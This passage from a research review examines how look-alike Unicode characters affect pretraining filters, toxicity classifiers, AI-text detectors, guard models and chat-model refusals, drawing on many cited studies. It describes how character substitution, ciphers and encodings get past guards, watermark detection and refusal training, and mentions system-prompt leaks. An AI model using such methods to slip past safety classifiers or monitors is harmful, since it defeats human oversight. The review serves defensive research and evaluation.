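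However, the missed Spanish was ordinary Spanish. A model may find it harder to learn a fact about a coronavirus, or to recall it later, if the training text has a Cyrillic с in the name and the user's question doesn't. Context would reduce this difficulty, especially for large models, but disguised text that gets past a filter is probably still less harmful than plain text would be, though how much less is unknown.

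The effect on refusals is even harder to predict. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, then to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model whose training data had individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

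Rathi and Radford suspect that the first model had only learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, look-alikes could confuse it, because they turn even a harmless question into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. This is a guess about one small model, but it would be easy to check.

Filtering may also work differently for abuse than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which developers filtered out toxic text and then gave the model safety training. Some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. Both groups suggested that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to reject it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true only of general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up anywhere, and not of precise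 facts that occur in few documents.

If they are right, the type of disguised text matters a great deal. The best-documented examples on the web are insults, not laboratory instructions. Disguised insults that get past a filter might make a model more abusive, help it recognize disguised abuse, or do neither. The four filtering studies don't show which, because they all removed knowledge rather than insults.

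### An experiment on spelling and safety

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varied the confusables in pretraining data and then measured refusals or other safety behaviour. Di Cristofaro suggested in 2025 that developers may need to account for homoglyphs in training, but did not test the effect.

Researchers could already test these effects by training models on four versions of a corpus that differ only in how one set of harmful documents appears: spelled normally, disguised with look-alike characters, disguised and then normalized, or left out. All four models would get the same refusal training, with normally spelled requests, and the same test questions in both plain and disguised spelling. Comparing the models trained on disguised and normally spelled documents would show how much the disguise hinders learning. Comparing the model trained on disguised documents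 with the one trained without them would show how much harm results when a filter misses them. The model trained on normalized documents would show whether normalization helps or, when done after filtering, only makes harmful text easier to learn.

The main practical difficulty is model size. Wei and colleagues could train a 70-million-parameter model in half an hour on one graphics card, but a model that small can't hold a conversation or refuse sensibly. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs fell under a computing contract worth $476,000. Rathi and Radford found clear differences in refusals at 1.8 billion parameters, which is probably the smallest size worth trying. The researchers would also have to choose how much disguised text to include. Because they have no count of confusables in web crawls, they would need to repeat the training with several different amounts.

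## Tests of toxicity classifiers, AI-text detectors and guard models

Testing a finished classifier takes far less compute than training a model on several spellings of one corpus. A researcher runs the classifier on a set of labelled texts, replaces some of their characters with confusables and runs it again. The words stay the same for a human reader, so any change in the classifier's output comes from the substitution.

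A classifier's recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and its miss rate is the share that it doesn't. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

### Toxicity classifiers

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, measured what an ordinary user could do without any access to the classifier. They used 1.8 million public comments with toxicity labels to list the 50,000 words most closely associated with toxicity, and a program then altered those words in the test comments. For each word, the program chose at random between scrambling the inner letters, replacing some letters with look-alikes and substituting a similarly spelled word. It also repeated harmless phrases at the end of the comment to dilute the toxic ones. Recall fell sharply for all four classifiers:

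| Classifier | Wikipedia comments, plain | Wikipedia comments, altered | Tweets, plain | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 82.2% | 34.4% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| fastText-based | 90.2% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| ELMo-based | 88.7% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 35.0% |
| BERT | 91.4% | 59.7% | 72.1% | 34.2% |

BERT, the best of the four on plain text, lost about a third of its recall on altered Wikipedia comments and more than half on altered tweets. By contrast, ten participants' toxicity ratings of 200 comments did not differ significantly between the plain and altered versions. Each participant saw either the plain or the altered version.

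The losses show that toxicity classifiers of the time were fragile, but how much look-alikes contributed is unclear, because most of the altered words contained none. The program used look-alikes for only about a third of these words, and then replaced each letter with a probability of 20%. A five-letter word therefore had a 67% chance of containing a look-alike if the program chose that method, and about a 22% chance overall.

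The results also indicate that the simplest classifier, which counts known words, ignores disguised words. After the alterations, it flagged far fewer toxic comments, but the number of harmless comments it flagged fell by an even larger proportion. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, therefore rose from 54% to 69%, as calculated from its published recall and F1 score.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and colleagues used only changes that a reader can't see, including look-alikes, invisible characters and direction controls. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes and reuses their method. A search program proposes altered versions of a sentence, sends them to the classifier and keeps those that lower the classifier's score for the correct answer. It then combines and varies these versions, up to a fixed number of changes. The program needs access to the classifier's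 scores but no knowledge of how the classifier works.

The 2022 study used this search to attack a BERT classifier for automated fact-checking. The search often selected names and main verbs, which factual claims depend on, and the changes also disrupted the system's later retrieval of evidence.

A search like this finds close to the worst case for a given number of changes, while Kurita and colleagues' random alterations are closer to what a careless user would produce. The random version is usually the better guide for corpus filters, because a person who posts on a forum never learns what score a filter gave the page and so can't run such a search unless the developer has published the classifier.

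### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. A developer could use one to keep machine-written pages out of training data. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020) tested a detector based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The detector's recall on machine-written text fell as look-alikes replaced more of the characters, reaching 0.26% in the worst case.

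*SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. It is also the source of the finding that replacing 10% of characters changed 70% of the tokens in one example text. Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors on up to five collections, each with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine-written ones. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the true labels perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. They chose it over the more familiar F1 score because F1 can mislead. On these collections, a detector that calls every text machine-written has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67.

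The average coefficient was 0.64 for plain text. It dropped to 0.17 with 5% of characters replaced, 0.10 with 10% and 0.01 with 20%. With every replaceable character replaced, it was −0.01. The 0.64 average includes some detectors that hardly worked on plain text, such as an old OpenAI detector that scored between −0.21 and 0.47. The better ones started at 0.8 or above and also fell to nearly zero.

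Why a detector fails depends on how it works. Three of the seven use perplexity, on the assumption that a language model can predict AI-written text more easily than human writing. Look-alike characters raise a text's perplexity, so these detectors are more likely to classify it as human-written. A fourth, Ghostbuster, also relies on token probabilities and fails for a similar reason.

Two of the detectors are RoBERTa classifiers. Creo and Pudasaini plotted the internal representations of one of them. Unaltered human and machine texts formed separate clusters, but altered texts of both kinds were mixed together in a third cluster, where the classifier had not been trained to tell them apart.

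The seventh detector looks for a watermark. The software that writes the text uses each token to choose a "green" list for the next one, and nudges the model towards tokens on that list. The detector counts green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens and γ the share that would be green by chance. Suppose that T is 200 and γ is 0.25. Ordinary text would have about 50 green tokens, and a watermarked text with 100 would have a z of 8.2, which is far beyond chance. A token counts as evidence only if both it and the one before it are intact. If look-alikes change 70% of the tokens independently, only 9% of neighbouring pairs survive. The surplus of green tokens falls from 50 to about 4.5 and z to 0.7, which unmarked text often reaches by luck. (This leaves out the extra tokens that look-alikes create.)

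The near-zero averages overstate the problem for two of the detectors, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster. Creo and Pudasaini replaced characters in the human texts as well as the machine-written ones. At high replacement rates, these two detectors labelled almost everything machine-written, so the coefficient fell to about zero. In practice, most human writers would not replace characters. Either detector would catch a student who disguised a machine-written essay this heavily, although it would also flag most human-written essays altered the same way. The other five detectors labelled almost everything human-written, so the student would evade them.

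### A plateau at 59%

More substitution doesn't always mean more evasion. In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, followed the 2020 design with another RoBERTa-based detector. Its score runs from 0 for human to 1 for machine-written, and the texts in this test were all machine-written:

| Substitution rate | Average replacements per text | Texts detected | Mean score |
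|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 87% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 68% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 60% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 59% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 59% | 0.584 |

At a substitution rate of 20%, about 67% of five-letter words contain a look-alike, and at 30% about 83% do, yet the number of texts that escape detection doesn't rise. It is therefore unlikely that escapes level off because look-alikes have already reached nearly every word at 20%.

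In every altered row, the mean score almost equals the share of texts detected, as one would expect if nearly every text scored close to 0 or close to 1. Individual texts apparently switch from "machine" to "human" abruptly rather than gradually, and those that switch have done so by the 20% level.

Why the other 59% are still labelled machine-written is unknown. Creanga and Dinu suggest that look-alikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, which explains why texts flip but not why some never do. The detector may default to "machine" for much of the text it can't process, in which case the 59% are not really successful detections. Even in ordinary spelling, it labelled 76.3% of formal human texts machine-written. Altering human texts in the same way would settle the question, because a detector with this default would flag many of those as well. Creanga and Dinu report no results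 for altered human texts.

The source of the texts may also matter. The full dataset draws equally on five sources, including Reddit and Wikipedia. The 41% flip rate is close to two fifths, so if the altered sample had the same balance, all the texts from two sources might have flipped and none from the other three. The match could be a coincidence, and a breakdown by source would show whether it is.

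Either way, the plateau is probably specific to this detector rather than a general effect of look-alikes. The detector in the 2020 study did not level off near 59%, and one of the RoBERTa classifiers in *SilverSpeak* labelled nearly everything as human after only 5% substitution.

Creanga and Dinu also tested a standard program that extracts verbs from text, a step in another kind of detector. With 30% substitution, the program failed outright on only 5.2% of texts, but 70% of the verbs it extracted had changed. A data pipeline with such a step would keep running and produce wrong results without warning.

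### Guard models

Most guard models are fine-tuned language models, so they have read far more text than a toxicity classifier of 2019, including misspelled text.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral, a general model, prompted to act as guards. They used 100 clearly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones. A program identified and altered every keyword in each request. None of the alterations used look-alikes from other scripts, and the closest was leetspeak.

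IBM's four Granite Guardian models behaved so differently from the other 11 that an average over all 15 would hide the main result:

| Alteration | Granite Guardian: misses | Granite Guardian: false alarms | Other 11: misses | Other 11: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Typing errors (mixed) | 1% | 21% | 23% | 1% |
| Spaces between letters | 1% | 7% | 22% | 1% |
| Leetspeak | 0% | 94% | 18% | 25% |
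| Vowels removed | 1% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Letter-shifting cipher | 33% | 58% | 91% | 3% |

The Granite Guardian models missed few harmful requests except those written in ciphers. But they also flagged between 92% and 99% of the safe requests in leetspeak, so they were reacting to the spelling and not to the request. The other 11 models mostly made the opposite error and let altered harmful requests through.

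Leetspeak is an exception for those 11 as well, because it raised their false alarms more than their misses. Bassani and Sanchez don't explain why. Leetspeak may be more common in abusive text than in polite text, which would lead a guard to associate it with abuse. Removing the vowels is rarer, and it caused the most misses of any keyword alteration in the table.

The averages understate how often a guard fails against a user who tries six ways of disguising the keywords, since only one has to work. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 10% of unsafe requests written in leetspeak but about 30% when Bassani and Sanchez counted the most successful disguise for each request. Similar character tricks also get past dedicated prompt-injection detectors, including commercial ones.

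There is less evidence on actual look-alike characters, and it is somewhat more reassuring. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included look-alike text. In a test with 520 prompts, look-alikes changed 5.5% of its predictions. However, the test used the same kind of substitution as the training data, so this figure probably makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

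### Reading a request and blocking it

The usual explanation for these failures is that the guard can't decode text that the chat model it protects can. Guards tend to be smaller, since they have to check every message quickly and with little compute, and their safety training covers a narrow set of labelled examples, mostly in normal spelling. They also typically return a verdict immediately, while a chat model can restate a garbled request in plain words before answering.

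According to an impossibility result, no filter much faster than the model it protects can reliably separate every harmful prompt from every harmless one. Fairoze and colleagues (2026) used this result to construct prompts that a fast filter can't decipher but the chat model can. The prompts got past four commercial systems and 14 open guards. The theorem doesn't imply that guards must fail on a Cyrillic а in an English word, because decoding it takes hardly any computation.

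The explanation fits the cipher tests well. When requests were written in a letter-shifting cipher, the 11 guards outside the Granite family missed 91% of the unsafe ones and flagged only 3% of the safe ones, so they classified nearly everything as safe. Bassani and Sanchez point out that general models can decode such ciphers.

Look-alikes are a different matter. A guard that passes a disguised request may have failed to read it, or it may have read it and still judged it safe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, tried to separate the two by examining the internal activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Their method has three steps:

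1. Fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the guard's activations so that it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones in plain spelling.
2. Apply the probe, without refitting it, to the guard's activations for altered prompts.
3. Compare the probe's reading with the guard's own verdict on the same prompt.

If the probe still detects the harmful prompts, the guard has represented their content in some form. The method can't show whether that information affects the guard's verdict.

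A probe can easily succeed for the wrong reasons, such as by picking up the difference in length between the harmful and harmless prompts. A conventional significance test suggested that Llama Guard had represented the content in 17 of 19 kinds of altered text, including several ciphers. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for length, chance patterns and prompts that the probe had already seen, only three of the 17 results remained. One of the results that disappeared had seemed the most dramatic in the study, because Llama Guard had appeared to represent the content of text in a cipher that it never blocked.

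Look-alike text passed all the controls for both guards. For Llama Guard, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 84.5% of the time in look-alike text, compared with 93.5% in plain spelling and 50% for guessing. The altered spelling therefore left most of the information about content intact. This is good evidence against the simple version of the explanation, at least for guards of this size.

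The opposite failure, in which a guard represents the harmful content but passes the prompt anyway, was uncommon. For harmful prompts containing look-alikes, Zhang and colleagues estimated the rate at 3% for Llama Guard and 4% for WildGuard, and neither figure was clearly above zero. For text with invisible characters, the estimates were 8% for Llama Guard and 7% for WildGuard, and both were clearly above zero. The probe tends to undercount these failures, so the true rates may be higher.

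Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts written in full-width letters, while WildGuard blocked none. WildGuard flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain spelling, so general leniency does not explain its result. The probe results for full-width text did not pass the controls for either guard, so it is unclear whether WildGuard failed to recognize the letters or recognized them but still did not block the prompts. A developer who tested only one of these guards would get a misleading idea of how guards in general handle full-width text.

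None of these studies gave the same altered requests to a guard and to the chat model it protects. Bassani and Sanchez tested only guards, and Zhang and colleagues state that they make no claim about chat models. The asymmetry is therefore inferred from separate experiments. It is well supported for small word-based classifiers and for ciphers. It is plausible for look-alikes and modern guards, but the probe results suggest that it accounts for only some of the misses.

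### Larger guards and general models

If reading ability were the whole problem, larger guards should do much better. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, provide the best recent comparison. They ran 15 guards, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, on Russian requests in plain and altered form. The alterations included character replacement, transliteration, inserted symbols and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, so the results don't isolate look-alikes. Three families of guards came in more than one size:

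| Guard | Parameters | Misses, plain | Misses, altered | False alarms, plain | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
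| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 32% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Size helped modestly in the first two families. A Qwen guard 13 times as large missed 15% of altered requests instead of 21%. The larger Llama Guard flagged less text overall than the smaller one, so it missed more requests, both plain and altered, but raised fewer false alarms. Bassani and Sanchez's English leetspeak results show the same pattern for these two models. The smaller one missed 7% and had a false alarm rate of 43%, while the larger one missed 10% and had a false alarm rate of 21%.

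Across guard families, training seems to matter more than size. The largest of the 15 guards, with 15 billion parameters, missed 40% of the altered requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has 0.6 billion parameters and which Oblakov and colleagues trained on altered text, missed 13%, the lowest rate of all. However, they built both the guard and the test, and five of the test's eight alterations also appeared in the training data. The guard also flagged 13% of harmless altered requests, more than most of the other guards did. Over repeated rounds of training, changes that reduced its misses on altered text tended to increase its false alarms, and vice versa.

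Such training can generalize poorly. When Oblakov and colleagues simulated text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, they accidentally mapped a handful of letters differently in the training data and the test. An early version of their guard model missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in this way. After they made the mappings match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. The rebalancing may account for some of the improvement, but a guard that had learned to handle wrong-layout text in general should not have been so sensitive to a few letters.

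General models are the hardest test of the explanation, because the same kind of model both chats and moderates. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 of them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to moderate Chinese text. They altered the text by splitting characters into their visible components or replacing components with similar shapes from other scripts. In nearly 177,000 comparisons, the alterations raised misses by 6.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4.7.

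The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text, but accuracy fell by just 5 points because many wrong decisions became right. A model that starts at 65% accuracy, as was typical in one part of the benchmark, would lose about 16 points of correct decisions and gain back about 11 from earlier mistakes. Much of the effect is therefore instability rather than a consistent drift towards letting abuse through.

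Two annotators who saw the altered characters one at a time, without context, identified the original character in 99% of cases. But annotators often disagreed about which texts were harmful, so the correct harmfulness labels were less certain.

Wang and colleagues also had each model write down what it saw, the message it inferred, and its verdict. Depending on how strictly they compared the answers, between 17% and 34% of responses first went wrong in reading the visible text, and another 10% to 15% in recovering the original message. Between 27% and 39% got both right but still gave the wrong verdict, so strong reading ability reduces the problem without removing it. Many of these wrong verdicts would have occurred in plain spelling too, given how often the models were wrong on the original text. Telling the models to expect disguised characters helped by only 1 or 2 points.

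### Test texts and real disguises

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text researchers altered with a program or according to a fixed catalogue. People trying to evade a filter choose which words to disguise, and can mix look-alikes with slang or misspellings. They may also disguise far more than they need to. The tweets Cooper and colleagues collected contained about 17 look-alikes each, whereas Bassani and Sanchez altered only keywords and the detector studies placed look-alikes at random.

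Realistic substitution rates depend on the setting. A web page with every possible letter replaced would fail the Gopher stop-word rule, but a long page with 5% to 20% of its characters replaced at random would pass. Most AI-text detectors failed at these lower rates. For abuse, the more relevant case is a single altered insult in an otherwise unaltered sentence, which none of these studies tests separately.

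Published test prompts may also have been in a guard's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had an accuracy of 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts used business or research settings to disguise their purpose, so they may also have been harder. But if a guard has memorized a published prompt, a few look-alikes could prevent it from recognizing the prompt without impairing its ability to interpret text, and the test would exaggerate the damage. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in their own probe, whose score for look-alike text fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when they tested it on unseen prompts only.

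The choice of prompts can also affect miss rates more than the spelling does. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the plain requests in Bassani and Sanchez's test, while the three Llama Guard models in Young's test missed between 78.2% and 95.5% of the harmful prompts, many of which were elaborate attempts to trick a model. A miss rate for altered text is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same text in plain spelling.

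Tests most often omit the false-alarm rate on altered text, which determines whether a classifier is useful on text with look-alikes. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 90% of unsafe leetspeak requests and flagged 21% of safe ones. Suppose it had the same rates for look-alikes and screened 1,000 pages that contained them. If 400 of the pages were harmful, roughly the share of hate speech in the sample of disguised tweets, it would flag 360 harmful pages and 126 harmless ones, so about three in four of its flags would be correct. If only 10 were harmful, because most of the look-alikes were decoration or typing errors, it would flag 9 harmful pages and 208 harmless ones, so a developer who discarded every flagged page would lose about 23 harmless pages for each harmful one.

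## Tests of refusal in chat models

A guard model only has to return a verdict, while a chat model can refuse a disguised request, help with it, misread it and answer a different question, or produce gibberish. Tests of whether refusals carry over to requests written in look-alike letters have to distinguish these outcomes, but many published tests don't.

### Reading and refusing

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the main reason to expect confusables to weaken refusal, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions written in forms that its safety training never included. It may then understand a harmful request without refusing it.

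The hypothesis is easier to test when written as a product:

share of harmful answers = r × (1 − f)

Here r is the share of harmful requests that the model reads correctly, and f is the share of those that it refuses. These invented numbers show what to expect from models of different strength:

| Model | r | f | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Middling | 90% | 50% | 45% |
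| Strong, same refusal training | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong, broader refusal training | 100% | 97% | 3% |

The weak model and the best one give almost the same share of harmful answers, so that share alone can't show whether refusal training has carried over to disguised text. A test also has to measure how often models misread the requests and, as with guard models, include the same requests in plain spelling. The hypothesis also doesn't predict that stronger models will be safer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that scale alone could make the problem worse, because larger models can read more kinds of disguised text, and that safety training has to become as broad as the model's abilities.

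To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognize that the request is harmful and then decline it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives evidence that a model can do the first without the second. Further training on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 cases, although the models' internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

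The original evidence for mismatched generalization came mostly from encoded text. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. In their main Base64 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode the requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 could decode Base64 and gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 requests, compared with 3% in plain text. Part of that increase came from other features of the prompt. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests, which is three requests compared with one in plain text. The rate was also 9% for GPT-4 with leetspeak, the encoding in the study most similar to look-alike characters, and 0% for Claude v1.3.

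The evidence from translation is stronger. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, according to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025). However, an English sentence written in look-alike letters is still English, so a model that can recover the words may also refuse the request as it would in ordinary spelling.

### Fifteen models in 2024

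Daniel and Pal (2024), in *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, ran the first broad test. They gave 15 models one query in each of 38 character sets. Of these sets, 28 were variants of the Latin alphabet, such as mathematical bold, circled and upside-down letters, and the rest were Greek variants, Japanese syllabaries and Braille. The test therefore covered mostly styled letters rather than Cyrillic look-alikes. Daniel and Pal sorted each outcome into one of three classes. Six of the models show the range:

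| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Hallucinations | Misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 1 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 2 | 1 |

The results support the hypothesis for weak models. Phi-3 Mini could not understand even "Can you understand me?" in any of the character sets, so its single unsafe outcome is not evidence about its safety training. Model size did not reliably predict reading ability. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, misread most of the queries, while Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, read most of them correctly.

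The scoring limits what the results can show about the stronger models. Its three classes are unsafe outcomes, hallucinations and misreadings, which add up to 38 in every row, and there is no class for a model that reads the query and refuses. Daniel and Pal report a direct correlation between understanding such text and giving unsafe answers, but under this scoring any model that understood more would have to score as less safe. They are cautious about calling the relationship causal.

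The unsafe outcomes were also fairly mild. Most were leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. GPT-4o's prompt had already leaked, so Daniel and Pal got that model to defend the flat-earth theory instead. They usually pressed the models to write in the unusual characters first, so the persuasion may have contributed as much as the characters. They mention that the same prompts often failed in plain text but give no rate for comparison.

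Two tables break down the same 570 tests, one by model and the other by character set, but the unsafe outcomes add up to 242 in one table and 222 in the other. This discrepancy hardly affects the contrast between Phi-3 Mini and GPT-4o, but it makes small differences between models or character sets unreliable.

### What newer models can read

Two tests from 2026 seem to disagree on whether current models can read look-alike characters. paultendo's *The new DDoS* found no reading failures when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed altered contracts. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues found characters that ChatGPT and Gemini could not identify, and used them to produce wrong answers to homework problems.

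The harder part of paultendo's test altered words such as "not" and "without", whose loss would reverse the meaning of a clause. Both models interpreted all of these words correctly in all five runs. They also kept all 28 uses of "not" in a set of medical instructions. paultendo thinks that context explains this because the contract sentence has only one coherent reading. However, one clause set no limit on a consultant's liability, and without "not" it would have set a limit, which is also coherent and more usual. The models must therefore have used the altered letters as well as the context. The sample is small because the five runs repeated one contract at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical.

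Alexander and colleagues wanted to discourage students from pasting homework into chatbots. They selected characters that people could read but models could not name, and used them mainly in place of digits. They also changed familiar textbook problems slightly, so that a model that missed the altered digit would tend to solve the textbook version. All 69 problems produced a wrong answer, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini.

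The 100% success rate is partly due to the method, since Alexander and colleagues kept trying until the model failed, making up to 12 attempts. The number of altered characters ranged from 0 to 10, so at least one failure involved no look-alike. Alexander and colleagues don't report how often the models solved the changed problems with ordinary digits.

The two results are compatible because the researchers used different characters and tasks. paultendo chose characters that look identical to Latin letters in common fonts, whether or not models knew them, while Alexander and colleagues chose only characters that models had already failed to name. The altered text also differed in how much the context could help. Most words in a contract can be worked out from the rest of the sentence, but a 7 in an equation could just as well be a 3. Alexander and colleagues also found that the models could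 still answer a familiar problem after nearly every character had changed. A model may even recall a missing word from memory rather than read it.

Harmful requests are mostly ordinary prose, so current frontier models can probably read them when they are written in look-alike letters, perhaps with errors in quantities or names. If so, r is close to 1 for these models, and their safety depends almost entirely on f. Neither test measured f because neither included harmful requests.

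### Refusal compared with plain spelling

The most useful measurement so far comes from *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, in which Maddula gave five small open models 300 harmful requests in plain text and again in Cyrillic look-alikes. An automated judge, given the original request, labeled each answer harmful, safe, a misreading or impossible to classify. The "safe" label included refusals and harmless redirections.

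| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, look-alikes | Misread, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 58.7% | 18.3% |

On average, the rate of harmful answers fell from 22.9% in plain text to 16.9% in look-alike characters, but the whole decrease came from Mistral, which refused hardly any of the plain-text requests. The other four models gave 70 harmful answers out of 1,200 in plain text and 77 in look-alikes. Among requests they read correctly, the rate rose from 5.8% to about 6.6%. The change was not statistically significant for any of the four.

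These models could read most of the look-alike text, which puts them in the middle range of ability where the hypothesis predicts a sharp rise in harmful answers. That rise didn't happen, and their refusal training seems to have carried over almost completely to this kind of substitution. Maddula reports GPT-OSS 20B separately because some of its runs used different settings. It gave three harmful answers out of 300 in both spellings.

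Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Of the 343 requests that produced a harmful answer in plain text, 82 produced a safe one when written in look-alike characters. Another 46 requests produced a harmful answer only in look-alikes. Maddula sampled each answer once, and chat models often vary between attempts, so some of these answers would probably have changed without the look-alikes. Repeating the plain-text requests would show how many answers change when the spelling stays the same.

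There are other reasons for caution. The look-alike prompts also ended in an emoji, and the models were compressed, which may have made them worse at processing text. The results could differ for larger models, whose developers use other training methods.

### Errors in scoring

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) tested look-alikes and styled letters, and counted between 10% (GPT-OSS 20B) and 92% (Mistral 7B) of attempts as successful. The success rate did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Among four DeepSeek models, it was 80%, 26%, 86% and 56% in order of increasing size.

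The test had no plain-text baseline, and its 92% for Mistral is almost the same as the 91% that Maddula found in plain text. The two studies used different requests, so the match may be partly coincidence. But a model that complies with nearly every plain-text request will also seem highly vulnerable to any disguise it can read.

Sarabamoun's scoring is also a problem because it relied mainly on keyword rules, with manual checks of ambiguous cases. Such rules can count an answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, even if the model misunderstood the request. This would explain Mistral's 90% attack success rate on encoded text, a category that included Base64 and leetspeak. In Maddula's test, the same model misread 97% of 300 Base64 requests and gave no harmful answers. It gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about attacking a database.

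Refusals in another language can cause the same error. A rule that searches for English phrases such as "I can't help" would count a refusal in Russian as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B produced Cyrillic text in response to 23 of Maddula's 300 look-alike prompts. Maddula's judge counted refusals in any language as safe, and Llama's actual rate of harmful answers was 2.3% (seven answers). If a rule also counted all 23 Cyrillic answers as harmful, the rate could reach 10%.

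A test that counts only harmful answers has the opposite flaw, because it scores misreadings as good behaviour. When requests were written in leetspeak, the average rate of harmful answers across the five models Maddula tested fell from 22.9% to 2.4%. But of the 343 requests that had produced harmful answers in plain text, 242 produced misreadings in leetspeak and only 67 produced safe answers. A more capable model might understand the same text and comply.

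A language model is a useful but imperfect judge of the answers. In Maddula's test, a human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels, including all 14 that marked an answer as harmful. In a separate sample of difficult cases in leetspeak and encoded text, where the judge had labelled answers as safe or as misreadings, the annotator agreed with only 15 of 25 labels. These labels separate r from f, so the harmful rate is more trustworthy than the explanation for it.

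People also disagree about what counts as harmful help. In June 2026, a hacker published answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 on sensitive subjects as proof of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety training. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the answers did not prove a jailbreak, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. By that standard, most of Daniel and Pal's leaked system prompts would not count as jailbreaks either.

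### Frontier models and training on altered text

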